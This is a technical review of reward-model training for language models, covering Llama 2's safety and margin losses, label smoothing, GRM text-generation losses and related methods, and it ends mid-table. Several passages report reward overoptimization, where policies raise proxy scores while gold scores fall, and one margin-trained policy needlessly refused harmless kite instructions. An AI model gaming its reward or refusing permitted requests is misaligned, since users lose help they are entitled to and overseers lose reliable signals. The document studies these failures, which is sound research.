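In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of two additions to the reward model's preference loss. One was a safety loss that trained the reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, and the other was a margin that required a larger score gap when annotators were surer of their choice. The safety loss mainly gave the scores a meaningful zero. The margin raised accuracy slightly and pushed the scores toward extremes, and later tests of margins on other models have had mixed results.

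### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for safety. The two standards can conflict, since detailed instructions for making a bomb may be helpful but are unsafe. Touvron and colleagues thought this tension "may confuse the reward model during training", because a single model would have to both pick the better response and identify adversarial prompts. They trained two separate networks instead.

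Llama 2's helpfulness and safety reward models can score the same response very differently. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, a refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

The two standards conflict, but this doesn't prove that two losses would interfere in a shared backbone. A model with one output has to compromise on the Ponzi explanation because a single score can't be both high and low. A model with two heads on a shared backbone would not have to compromise, but the comparison includes no jointly trained model of either kind.

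The results on mixed data suggest that interference may have been modest. The helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, was 62.8% accurate on the safety test set, compared with 64.5% for the safety model. The safety model did worse on helpfulness, at 56.2% compared with the helpfulness model's 63.2%, but only a tenth of its training mix was helpfulness data. Touvron and colleagues found that this helpfulness data particularly helped on safety pairs where both responses were safe.

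### The safety loss

Annotators working on safety also recorded whether the responses were safe. In 18% of pairs the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out pairs where the chosen response was unsafe and the rejected one safe, because it assumed people prefer safer responses.

Let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The standard loss for a yes-or-no label, and probably the one Meta used, is binary cross-entropy on each response's own score:

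$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,s\log\sigma(r(x,y)) + (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y))\big)\big]$$

Here $\sigma(r)$ serves as the predicted probability that the response is safe, so a raw score of zero corresponds to 0.5. Meta trained the safety model with and without the extra loss:

| Measure on the safety test set (%) | Without safety loss | With safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on pairs | 63.7 | 64.5 |
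| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Both safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Both unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 | 73.0 | 90.4 |

The last row, the recall of unsafe responses, rose by 17.4 points, while accuracy on pairs rose by only 0.8. The gains differ because the preference loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so both scores can shift together without changing it. Suppose two unsafe responses to one prompt have raw scores of 2 and 1. The preference loss is 0.31 and the average safety loss is 1.72. Subtracting 3 from both scores gives −1 and −2, which leaves the preference loss at 0.31 and cuts the safety loss to 0.22. The model now classifies both responses as unsafe, and their ranking is unchanged.

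In 82% of the pairs, both responses have the same safety label, so the label mostly provides information about how high the scores should be. In the other 18%, it agrees with the annotator's choice. Meta had removed the pairs in which it would disagree, so the safety loss never conflicted with a preference label. This may help explain why accuracy didn't fall in any category. It also means the experiment could not reveal an obvious possible distortion, a low score for a response that people prefer despite its unsafe label.

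The gain in recall is also hard to interpret without precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe. A model that gave every response a negative score would have a recall of 100%. The original model's 73.0% depends on where zero happened to fall among its scores. A fairer test would be to choose a cutoff for that model after training, then compare the two models' precision at equal recall. One cutoff can't correct for score levels that differ between prompts, so the model trained with the safety loss might still do better.

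Meta did need a meaningful level, because it combined the two reward models with a cutoff when it trained the policy by reinforcement learning. With $R_s$ and $R_h$ for the safety and helpfulness scores, the combined reward was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding a constant to every raw safety score would keep the safety model's rankings the same but change which responses are rewarded for helpfulness. On the safety test set, the 0.15 cutoff had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 45% of unsafe responses scored above it. The Ponzi explanation, with a safety score of 0.21, would also be above the cutoff, and on an untagged prompt its reward would be its helpfulness score of 0.98.

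Other reward models don't always have a usable zero. The best one that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained in *HelpSteer2-Preference* learned to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 before it learned from comparisons, yet its final scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. They recommend using a comparison-trained model's scores only to compare responses to the same prompt. Score levels can still be meaningful, however. Llama 2's average reward scores rose with annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale, for both helpfulness and safety.

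### The margin term

Llama 2's annotators also rated how much better the chosen response was. Meta put this rating into the helpfulness model's preference loss as a margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is part of the preference loss, so there is no auxiliary weight λ, and the size of $m$ determines the strength of the effect. Meta tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for its four ratings, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and also tried larger margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

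If the model scores the preferred response one point above the other, the loss without a margin is 0.31 and the gradient with respect to this gap has magnitude 0.27. With a margin of 3, they are 2.13 and 0.88, so the model keeps learning from a pair it already ranks correctly. *APLOT* (2025) explains that this pressure to widen the gap is strong until the gap reaches the margin and then fades. When the gap equals the margin, the gradient's magnitude is still 0.5.

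| Accuracy on the helpfulness test set (%) | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The large margin helped most on the clearest pairs and slightly hurt the closest ones. Touvron and colleagues consider the clear pairs the most important for improving the policy. But as Llama 2's responses improved, each new batch of comparisons had a smaller share of clear pairs and a larger share of close ones, which would reduce the benefit of a large margin.

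The margin also pushed test-set scores toward two extremes, and the larger margin did so more strongly, because a margin raises the score gap that minimizes the loss. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and everyone, including the dissenters, rates their own choice "significantly better". The ordinary preference loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, which correctly predicts a 90% preference. With a margin of 3, it is lowest at about 5.1, which corresponds to a 99.4% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. The ranking is still right, but the gap overstates how much annotators agree.

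Such shifts in the scores matter for policy training, which uses the size of the reward as well as the ranking. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to them and suggest further work on calibration. They standardized the combined reward before using it, which corrects the average and the spread but does not remove either peak from a two-peaked distribution.

### Margins and label smoothing on other models

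Yang and colleagues tested a margin as one of the baselines for their text-generation loss, computing it from scores already attached to the responses in their dataset. They also tested *label smoothing*, which treats each preference label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong. Its usual form, with $g$ for the score gap, is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)\big]$$

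With their ε of 0.1, this loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, and at larger gaps it pulls the two scores back together. A margin instead pushes gaps wider.

| RewardBench average (%) | Plain loss | Margin | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons | 64.5 | 66.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons | 68.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
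| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 |

The margin helped Gemma with both dataset sizes and hurt Mistral with both. Label smoothing hurt Gemma with the smaller dataset and helped it with the larger one. The results don't include the spread across random seeds, so some of these changes may be noise.

For Mistral trained on 40,000 comparisons, most of the change in RewardBench scores came from the reasoning category, which tests mathematics and code. Accuracy there was 57.9% with the plain loss, 43.6% with the margin and 79.7% with label smoothing. Smoothing lowered accuracy on safety from 74.7% to 67.5% and on difficult chat from 50.7% to 47.1%, but the average rose by 3.9 points. A developer who cared mostly about safety would therefore judge smoothing worse than the plain loss, despite its higher average.

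Held-out accuracy barely reflected these changes. On comparisons from the same source as the training data, neither method changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 0.8 points at either dataset size.

The label smoothing formula in Yang and colleagues' appendix has the same score gap in both terms, which would only multiply the ordinary loss by 0.8. This is probably a misprint. But if their code matched the formula, the experiment did not test label smoothing, and the differences from the ordinary loss would be almost entirely due to chance, because their optimizer largely cancels a constant factor in the loss.

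They also optimized responses against reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. The margin made best-of-n selection somewhat more robust. With label smoothing on Mistral, the reward model's score rose while the gold score fell rapidly, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Smoothing had given the best of the three RewardBench averages on the same backbone with 40,000 comparisons.

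The margin didn't prevent overoptimization under reinforcement learning either. In one example, a person asked how to launch a simple kite in a light wind. The policy trained against the margin model declined to give specific instructions and recommended consulting a kite-flying organization.

### Other ways to use the strength of a preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the margin loss with a *scaled* loss, which multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by its strength rating, from 1 to 3. The scaled loss doesn't require any particular gap between the two responses' scores. It works like showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once. They trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models on 6,766 comparisons and tuned the learning rate for each loss. The plain and margin losses both averaged 91.5% on RewardBench, and the scaled loss averaged 92.7%.

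Despite the tie, the margin raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6%, but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8% and on difficult chat from 80.3% to 78.5%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the scaled loss because of this comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the name "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" for a scaled loss with multipliers of 1, 3 and 10, so results reported for "margins" don't always concern the same method.

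All these methods depend on reliable strength ratings. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that ignoring the distance between responses can make a reward model overfit noisy data, but the strength ratings are noisy too. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on which response was better and by how much, the raw ratings scored only 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.878 after the researchers dropped outlying ratings, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs with no clear winner. A fixed margin applied to the raw ratings would have pushed the model toward large score gaps on some pairs that annotators disagreed about.

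Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nobody has a model of human judgment from which margins such as 3, 2 and 1 would follow. They learn the boundaries between ratings from the data instead. If $\zeta_k$ is the upper boundary of rating $k$, their model is

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - g)$$

This loss penalizes a score gap that is too large for a rating of "slightly better", which a margin does not. Training also needs a penalty on the squared boundaries, because otherwise the model can keep lowering its loss by scaling up the scores and boundaries together.

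The experiments used three backbones and two datasets. On RewardBench, the version with symmetric boundaries beat the margin loss in five of six settings and tied in the sixth. On RM-Bench, it won four of six. Of the two older methods, the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six settings on RewardBench, but the margin loss won four of six on RM-Bench. Each result comes from one random seed, and these comparisons don't include the plain preference loss, so they can't show whether a margin is better than no margin.

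Afsharrad and colleagues did include the plain loss in a separate test with Llama 8B, where it produced 433 ranking errors on RewardBench, against 282 with learned boundaries. The average size of an error also fell from 3.83 points to 0.50, which they interpret as much less confidence in wrong answers. But the penalty on the boundaries also keeps the scores small, which probably explains some of the drop. Dividing each error by the model's typical score gap would give a fairer comparison.

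Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every training label up or down by one level at random. The RewardBench average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates noisy ratings. The result could also occur because exact strength ratings contribute little to ranking accuracy and most of the useful information is in which response was preferred.

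## A text-generation loss on the reward model's hidden states

A text-generation loss acts on the reward model's hidden features, whereas a margin or a safety label adds requirements on its scores. In their two-headed Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), Yang and colleagues keep training the original language head from pretraining to protect the features learned there. This loss made their reward models more accurate, mainly on data unlike the training set, and the models held up better when optimized against. Another group found that the same loss made reward models worse than using no extra loss, but mostly at weights that Yang and colleagues had already found too large.

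### How a new head can damage old features

The backbone is pretrained, but the reward head usually starts with random weights $w$. With a linear head, the gradient of the preference loss with respect to the chosen response's features is

$$-\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,w$$

and the rejected response's gradient is the same with the opposite sign. Training therefore pushes the features of chosen responses along $w$ and those of rejected responses the other way. At the first step $w$ is random, so the backbone begins by rearranging its features around a direction that means nothing, and it may lose some of what it learned in pretraining. Kumar and colleagues described this effect in 2022, with experiments on image tasks, and Yang and colleagues expected the same trouble in reward models.

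Freezing the backbone avoids the damage, but leaves the head with features not trained for judging responses. Yang and colleagues compared both options with GRM on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. They trained on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. Two of the test sets came from elsewhere: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human preferences between answers to questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark.

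| Training comparisons | Test set (accuracy, %) | Frozen backbone | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
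| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a frozen backbone on HHH-Alignment, which Yang and colleagues attribute to damaged features. This is weaker evidence of damage than it looks. The two models scored about the same on MT-Bench, and HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so a difference of 3.7 points is about eight comparisons. The frozen model also had a two-layer head, while the fine-tuned one had a linear head. A model that overfits 8,000 pairs would show the same pattern even if its head had not started out random. A cleaner test would train the head on the frozen backbone before letting the backbone change.

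GRM's gains are better established than the explanation for them, because they appear in all nine rows. With 400,000 comparisons, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on held-out Unified-Feedback data and by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. An auxiliary loss that improves robustness should produce this pattern, with most of the benefit on unfamiliar data.

### Three versions of the text loss

GRM weights the text loss by α and the preference loss by $1-\alpha$. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01 with a two-layer reward head and 0.001 with a linear one. At values this small, α and the auxiliary weight λ are nearly equal.

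They tried three text losses. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Write $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ for the probabilities from the language head, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the original model, and set $\beta = 0.1$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

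Running the original model alongside the new one takes a lot of memory, so another version leaves out $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{no-ref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

This makes the loss depend on length. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, so a long chosen response starts with a much lower probability than a short rejected one. If the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and each token has a log-probability of −1, the loss for the pair starts at 10. With the reference model, it would start at 0.69 regardless of length.

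The simplest version drops the rejected response as well. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^+|x)\big)\big]$$

The usual SFT loss is $-\log\pi_{\text{LM}}(y^+|x)$. For the 200-token response, it would be 200, while this one is 20, because $-\log\sigma(z)$ is almost exactly $-z$ when $z$ is very negative. The unusual form therefore acts like the usual loss with a tenth of the weight, so α = 0.01 should correspond to about 0.001 with the usual loss. Yang and colleagues' results fit this. When they switched to the usual loss, α = 0.001 worked about as well as their default had, and 0.005 worked less well.

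The SFT version was the most consistent of the three. All three performed about equally with 400,000 comparisons, but with 40,000, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 71.6% for DPO, 76.6% for DPO without the reference model and 78.7% for SFT.

### The derivation and where it breaks

Yang and colleagues arrive at these losses by asking for a reward model that an adversary would find hard to exploit. The adversary is a policy that looks for high scores while paying a penalty for moving away from the original model:

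$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{ L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big]\Big\}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much the adversary counts. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The best policy for the adversary has a known formula, in which $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The adversary's maximum is then $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\theta(x)]$.

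$$\pi^*_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

2. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_\theta(x)$$

3. The level of the scores needs fixing, because otherwise the model could shrink the adversary's term without limit by lowering every score. Yang and colleagues assume that the chosen responses have an average score of zero. Averaging the formula in step 2 over them turns the adversary's term into $-\gamma\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi^*_\theta(y^+|x)]$ plus a constant. This is an SFT loss on the chosen responses.
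4. They rewrite a share α of the preference loss with the same formula. $Z_\theta$ cancels between the two responses, which leaves the DPO loss.
5. They replace $\pi^*_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{LM}}$, the output of a separate language head on the same backbone.

Until step 5, the derivation concerns only the reward, because $\pi^*_\theta$ is the reward in another notation. Making a chosen response more probable under $\pi^*_\theta$ means lowering the scores of other responses the original model might write, relative to the chosen one. That would penalize the score directly and would be a sensible defense against overoptimization, which depends on overrated responses.

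The language head has its own output weights, so it can make the chosen responses more probable without changing the scores. With a frozen backbone, it could not affect the scores at all. The derivation therefore suggests which losses to try but doesn't guarantee that they make the reward model any harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues say they relax the link between the reward and the policy because $Z_\theta$ is a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute.

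They also tried a penalty on the reward, without $Z_\theta$, that encourages high scores for chosen responses. The RewardBench average rose from 68.2% to 69.8% with 400,000 comparisons and fell from 64.5% to 63.2% with 40,000. These results are weak evidence for or against the derivation, since $Z_\theta$ was the part that held down the scores of other responses. Without it, the model can reduce the penalty by raising all scores together.

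Changing the text used to train the language head gives a better clue to what the text loss does. Yang and colleagues used web pages, scientific papers and books instead of the chosen responses. With 400,000 comparisons, this version did as well as the standard one, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench. With 40,000, it achieved half of the standard version's gain on HHH-Alignment (74.5%) and nearly all of it on MT-Bench (72.9%). Books and web pages contain no information about which response people chose, so most of the benefit probably comes from preserving the backbone's features. The rest could come from the preferences implicit in the chosen responses, or from training on text that resembles what the model scores.

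### Gains and losses on RewardBench

In the comparisons above, GRM had a two-layer reward head and ordinary fine-tuning had a linear one, so some of GRM's gain might come from the head. The RewardBench results include GRM with a linear head, which removes this difference.

| RewardBench average (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRM, linear head, SFT | GRM, linear head, no reference | GRM, two-layer head, SFT | GRM, two-layer head, no reference |
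|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons | 64.5 | 69.5 | 61.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons | 68.2 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons | 68.2 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons | 76.3 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

With the SFT loss and a linear head, the average rose by 3.2 to 10.1 points across all four settings. This reward model also beat an ensemble of three ordinary reward models every time, and it required training only one model.

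The average fell only for Gemma with 40,000 comparisons, a linear head and no reference model. Its accuracy on reasoning dropped from 64.8% to 51.2%, which is close to guessing. The SFT loss, which also counts as a text-generation loss, raised the same score to 77.0% with the same backbone, comparisons and type of head, a difference of about 26 points between the two losses.

Some categories got worse even where the average rose. With a two-layer head and 40,000 comparisons, both versions of GRM on Gemma lost about three points on reasoning and gained about ten or more on safety. On Mistral with 40,000 comparisons, the largest gain was in reasoning, which rose by 24.6 points to 82.5% with the SFT loss and a linear head. But label smoothing, which trains no language head, did nearly as well on reasoning, so ordinary fine-tuning had evidently gone wrong in this category and more than one kind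 of regularization could fix it.

Yang and colleagues also compared values of α on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, the test sets on which they report their gains. If those results influenced their choice of 0.01, the reported gains on those two sets are somewhat overstated.

### Optimizing against GRM

Yang and colleagues tested GRM with the same optimization tests as the margin and label smoothing. In the best-of-n test, they drew up to 405 responses per prompt. With a Mistral backbone, the responses GRM selected had gold scores about 1.5 above the starting point, compared with only about 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. Past a KL divergence of 4, the gold scores for some of the other methods leveled off or fell even though the scores from their own reward models kept rising.

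They also trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. They set the penalty for moving away from the starting policy to zero, a harsher test than normal practice. When the policy was trained against the ordinary reward model, its gold score fell steadily while its proxy score rose, whereas both scores rose with GRM.

GRM kept its advantage when Yang and colleagues added 25% label noise to the training data. Overoptimization became more severe with most of the other reward models, but GRM's gold scores still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterward. This fits the idea that the text loss protects general features, since a mislabeled response is still ordinary, readable text.

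GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also preferred the policies trained with GRM. On 100 prompts, they won 68 and lost 27 against policies trained with the ordinary reward model when both reward models used Gemma, and won 73 and lost 21 when both used Mistral. These counts only compare policies and don't measure whether the answers were good. On the kite question that the margin-trained policy had avoided answering, the GRM policy gave a friendly step-by-step guide, but one step was to attach the kite to a sturdy pole or frame.

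### The dispute over GRM's weight

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that GRM is unstable because predicting text and judging it are conflicting objectives. They trained it on 40,000 comparisons with text-generation loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Its RewardBench score varied between about 45% and 65%, below the ordinary reward model's at every weight.

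Results at three of those weights reveal little about GRM as its inventors use it. Yang and colleagues recommend 0.01 or 0.001 and report that 0.1 gives poor results on unfamiliar data. The two largest weights might not even produce a sensible reward model. If α is 1, the factor $1-\alpha$ removes the preference loss, and if α is 10, the factor is −9 and the model learns to score rejected responses higher. Zhang and colleagues call the setting a "weight ratio", so they may have used λ instead, which would avoid this problem, but a λ of 10 would still be about a thousand times the larger recommended value.

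At the remaining value, α = 0.01, Zhang and colleagues' finding contradicts their own main table. For Gemma with 40,000 comparisons, the table lists 64.2% for the ordinary reward model and 66.6% and 66.8% for GRM with a two-layer head, the version that uses α = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues took these GRM figures from Yang and colleagues' paper and don't explain why GRM falls below the baseline in their own test.

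One reason could be the form of the text loss, which Zhang and colleagues describe in this experiment as next-token prediction. If they used the usual SFT loss, a weight of 0.01 would regularize about ten times as strongly as it does in GRM. However, they also write that they strictly followed the original implementation, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Another possible reason is a linear head, for which Yang and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.001.

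Their results for Mistral make the claim even harder to accept. With 40,000 comparisons, they report scores of 74.9% to 76.4% for the four versions of GRM, while Yang and colleagues reported 77.8% to 78.6%. The critics don't explain the difference. If their lower scores come from new training runs, they have replicated GRM's advantage themselves, because their ordinary reward model scored 68.5%.

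The objection has some merit, and the best evidence for it comes from Yang and colleagues. With the usual SFT loss and 40,000 comparisons, raising the loss's weight from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 70.3%, so the fivefold increase removed about four-fifths of the gain. With 400,000 comparisons, the same increase lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. A developer with little data who tries weights that differ by factors of ten could easily miss the useful range and conclude that the loss does nothing.

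Comparing the same numerical weight across different losses also makes little sense. Zhang and colleagues tried the same four weights for their own method, which adds a loss on attribute ratings, and found it much more stable. But a text loss that sums over the tokens of a response can be a hundred times as large as a squared error on a rating, so a weight of 0.1 might be far too strong for the text loss and mild for the rating loss.

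Zhang and colleagues' optimization tests are a more serious challenge. With the same gold reward model that Yang and colleagues used, the gold score with GRM rose quickly and then declined under PPO. In best-of-n selection with Gemma, it rose slowly and leveled off. Zhang and colleagues then trained the reward models on a different preference dataset, Skywork, but still drew the test prompts from Unified-Feedback. The gold score with GRM on Gemma then fell as best-of-n selection became stronger, although it rose under PPO. On Mistral, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear overoptimization. The text loss can apparently delay overoptimization without preventing it.

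The text-generation loss also doesn't stop a reward model from relying on style. Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter GRM model on RM-Bench. It was 83.5% accurate when the right answer was more detailed than the wrong one, and 48.6% accurate when the wrong answer was more detailed. Most of the other reward models they tested had a similar gap. Well-preserved pretrained features include length and level of detail, and the reward head can use them.

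### Related methods and an independent test

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) independently tested Yang and colleagues' SFT loss in *GRAM*, using it as a baseline for their own method. They trained Llama backbones of two sizes on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback.

| Backbone | Test set (accuracy, %) | Frozen backbone | Ordinary fine-tuning | With text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Unified-Feedback | 66.6 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
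| Llama 8B | RewardBench | 74.9 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 8B | HHH-Alignment | 77.5 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3B | Unified-Feedback | 63.0 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3B | RewardBench | 70.5 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3B | HHH-Alignment | 67.5 | 76.1 | 72.4 |

On every test, the loss helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. Wang and colleagues conclude that its effect depends on the model. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the loss helped Yang and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Wang and colleagues don't state the weight they gave the loss, and the smaller model may have needed a different one.

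The results with frozen backbones suggest that the text loss may help by preventing fine-tuning from damaging the features. On the two unfamiliar test sets, the loss helped the Llama backbone for which freezing beat ordinary fine-tuning and hurt the one for which it didn't. If the loss works by preventing damage, it should not help where fine-tuning did none. But Gemma with 400,000 comparisons doesn't fit this pattern, because on HHH-Alignment a frozen backbone was 7 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning and GRM still gained 6.4. The pattern also rests on only two Llama models.

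Wang and colleagues' own method, GRAM, is a generative reward model trained on the two losses in separate stages. It first learns to generate both responses to a prompt, without preference labels. It then trains on the preference labels, with label smoothing, to identify the better response. There is no loss weight to tune, and the text loss can't interfere with the preference loss in the second stage.

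GRAM averaged 85.1% on RewardBench with the 8B model, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary generative reward model, and 83.6% compared with 78.8% with the 3B model. Leaving out the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. The choice of first-stage text mattered here too. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries, accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% when the first-stage text contained no summaries, and 74.7% when it consisted entirely of summaries.

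Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, went back to joint training, with DPO as the text loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{DPO}}$$

A λ of 0.2 is about twenty times GRM's default. It may be tolerable because the DPO loss with a reference model starts at 0.69 per pair, the same as a preference loss with a reward gap of zero. Liu and colleagues trained models on each of five preference datasets. Average accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.1% with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and by 3.4 to 4.8 points with two versions of Mistral 7B. The Phi-2 result is more reliable because the new method used three times the baseline's learning rate on Mistral. Liu and colleagues also found that the added loss sped up learning and overfitting, so training had to stop early.

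They then tested the models on related RewardBench questions. The average gain over the baseline was 7.8 points for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 6.8 for the other version, but most of the gain came from models trained on one or two of the five datasets. For Phi-2 they report an average gain of 8.35 points, but this is the sum of the five differences, and the mean is 1.7.

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments points to a possible distortion. They had a jointly trained model and a separate DPO model of similar quality write responses, then scored these with the joint model's reward head and with a separately trained reward model. The reward head almost always gave its own language head's responses a bigger advantage than the separate reward model did. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the two heads share a standard of quality. It could equally mean that the reward head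 has learned to favor its own model's phrasing, which the people who made the comparisons may not prefer. The risk would be greatest when the policy starts from the same backbone, because it would already write in the favored style. GRM could have the same bias, since its two heads share features in the same way. One check would be to test whether, among responses that people rate equally, the reward still rises with the probability that the language head gives them.

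## Attribute ratings trained alongside comparisons

A text-generation loss mostly preserves what the backbone already knows. A loss on ratings adds human judgments from annotators, who score each response for qualities such as correctness and verbosity instead of only picking a winner. Zhang and colleagues, who criticize GRM, train a comparison head and a rating head on one backbone, and both heads improve on most tests. But the ratings introduce a second standard of quality, and the theory behind the method doesn't cover cases where the two standards differ.

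### What the ratings contain

The ratings in most of these experiments come from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict all five ratings by minimizing the squared error.

The argument for ratings is that a model that has to predict verbosity must represent it separately, and so should be less likely to mistake length for quality. Ratings also put scores on a common scale across prompts, so a 4 on one prompt means a better response than a 2 on another.

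| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Correctness ratings nearly duplicate helpfulness ratings, while verbosity ratings are almost unrelated to them. To get a single score for training policies, Wang, Dong and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, giving complexity and verbosity no weight.

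### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Rating datasets and comparison datasets usually contain different prompts, so it is hard to tell which kind of label works better. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the source of the scaled loss, avoided this problem by having annotators rate both responses to a prompt and then choose between them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label.

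| Training labels | RewardBench average (%) |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
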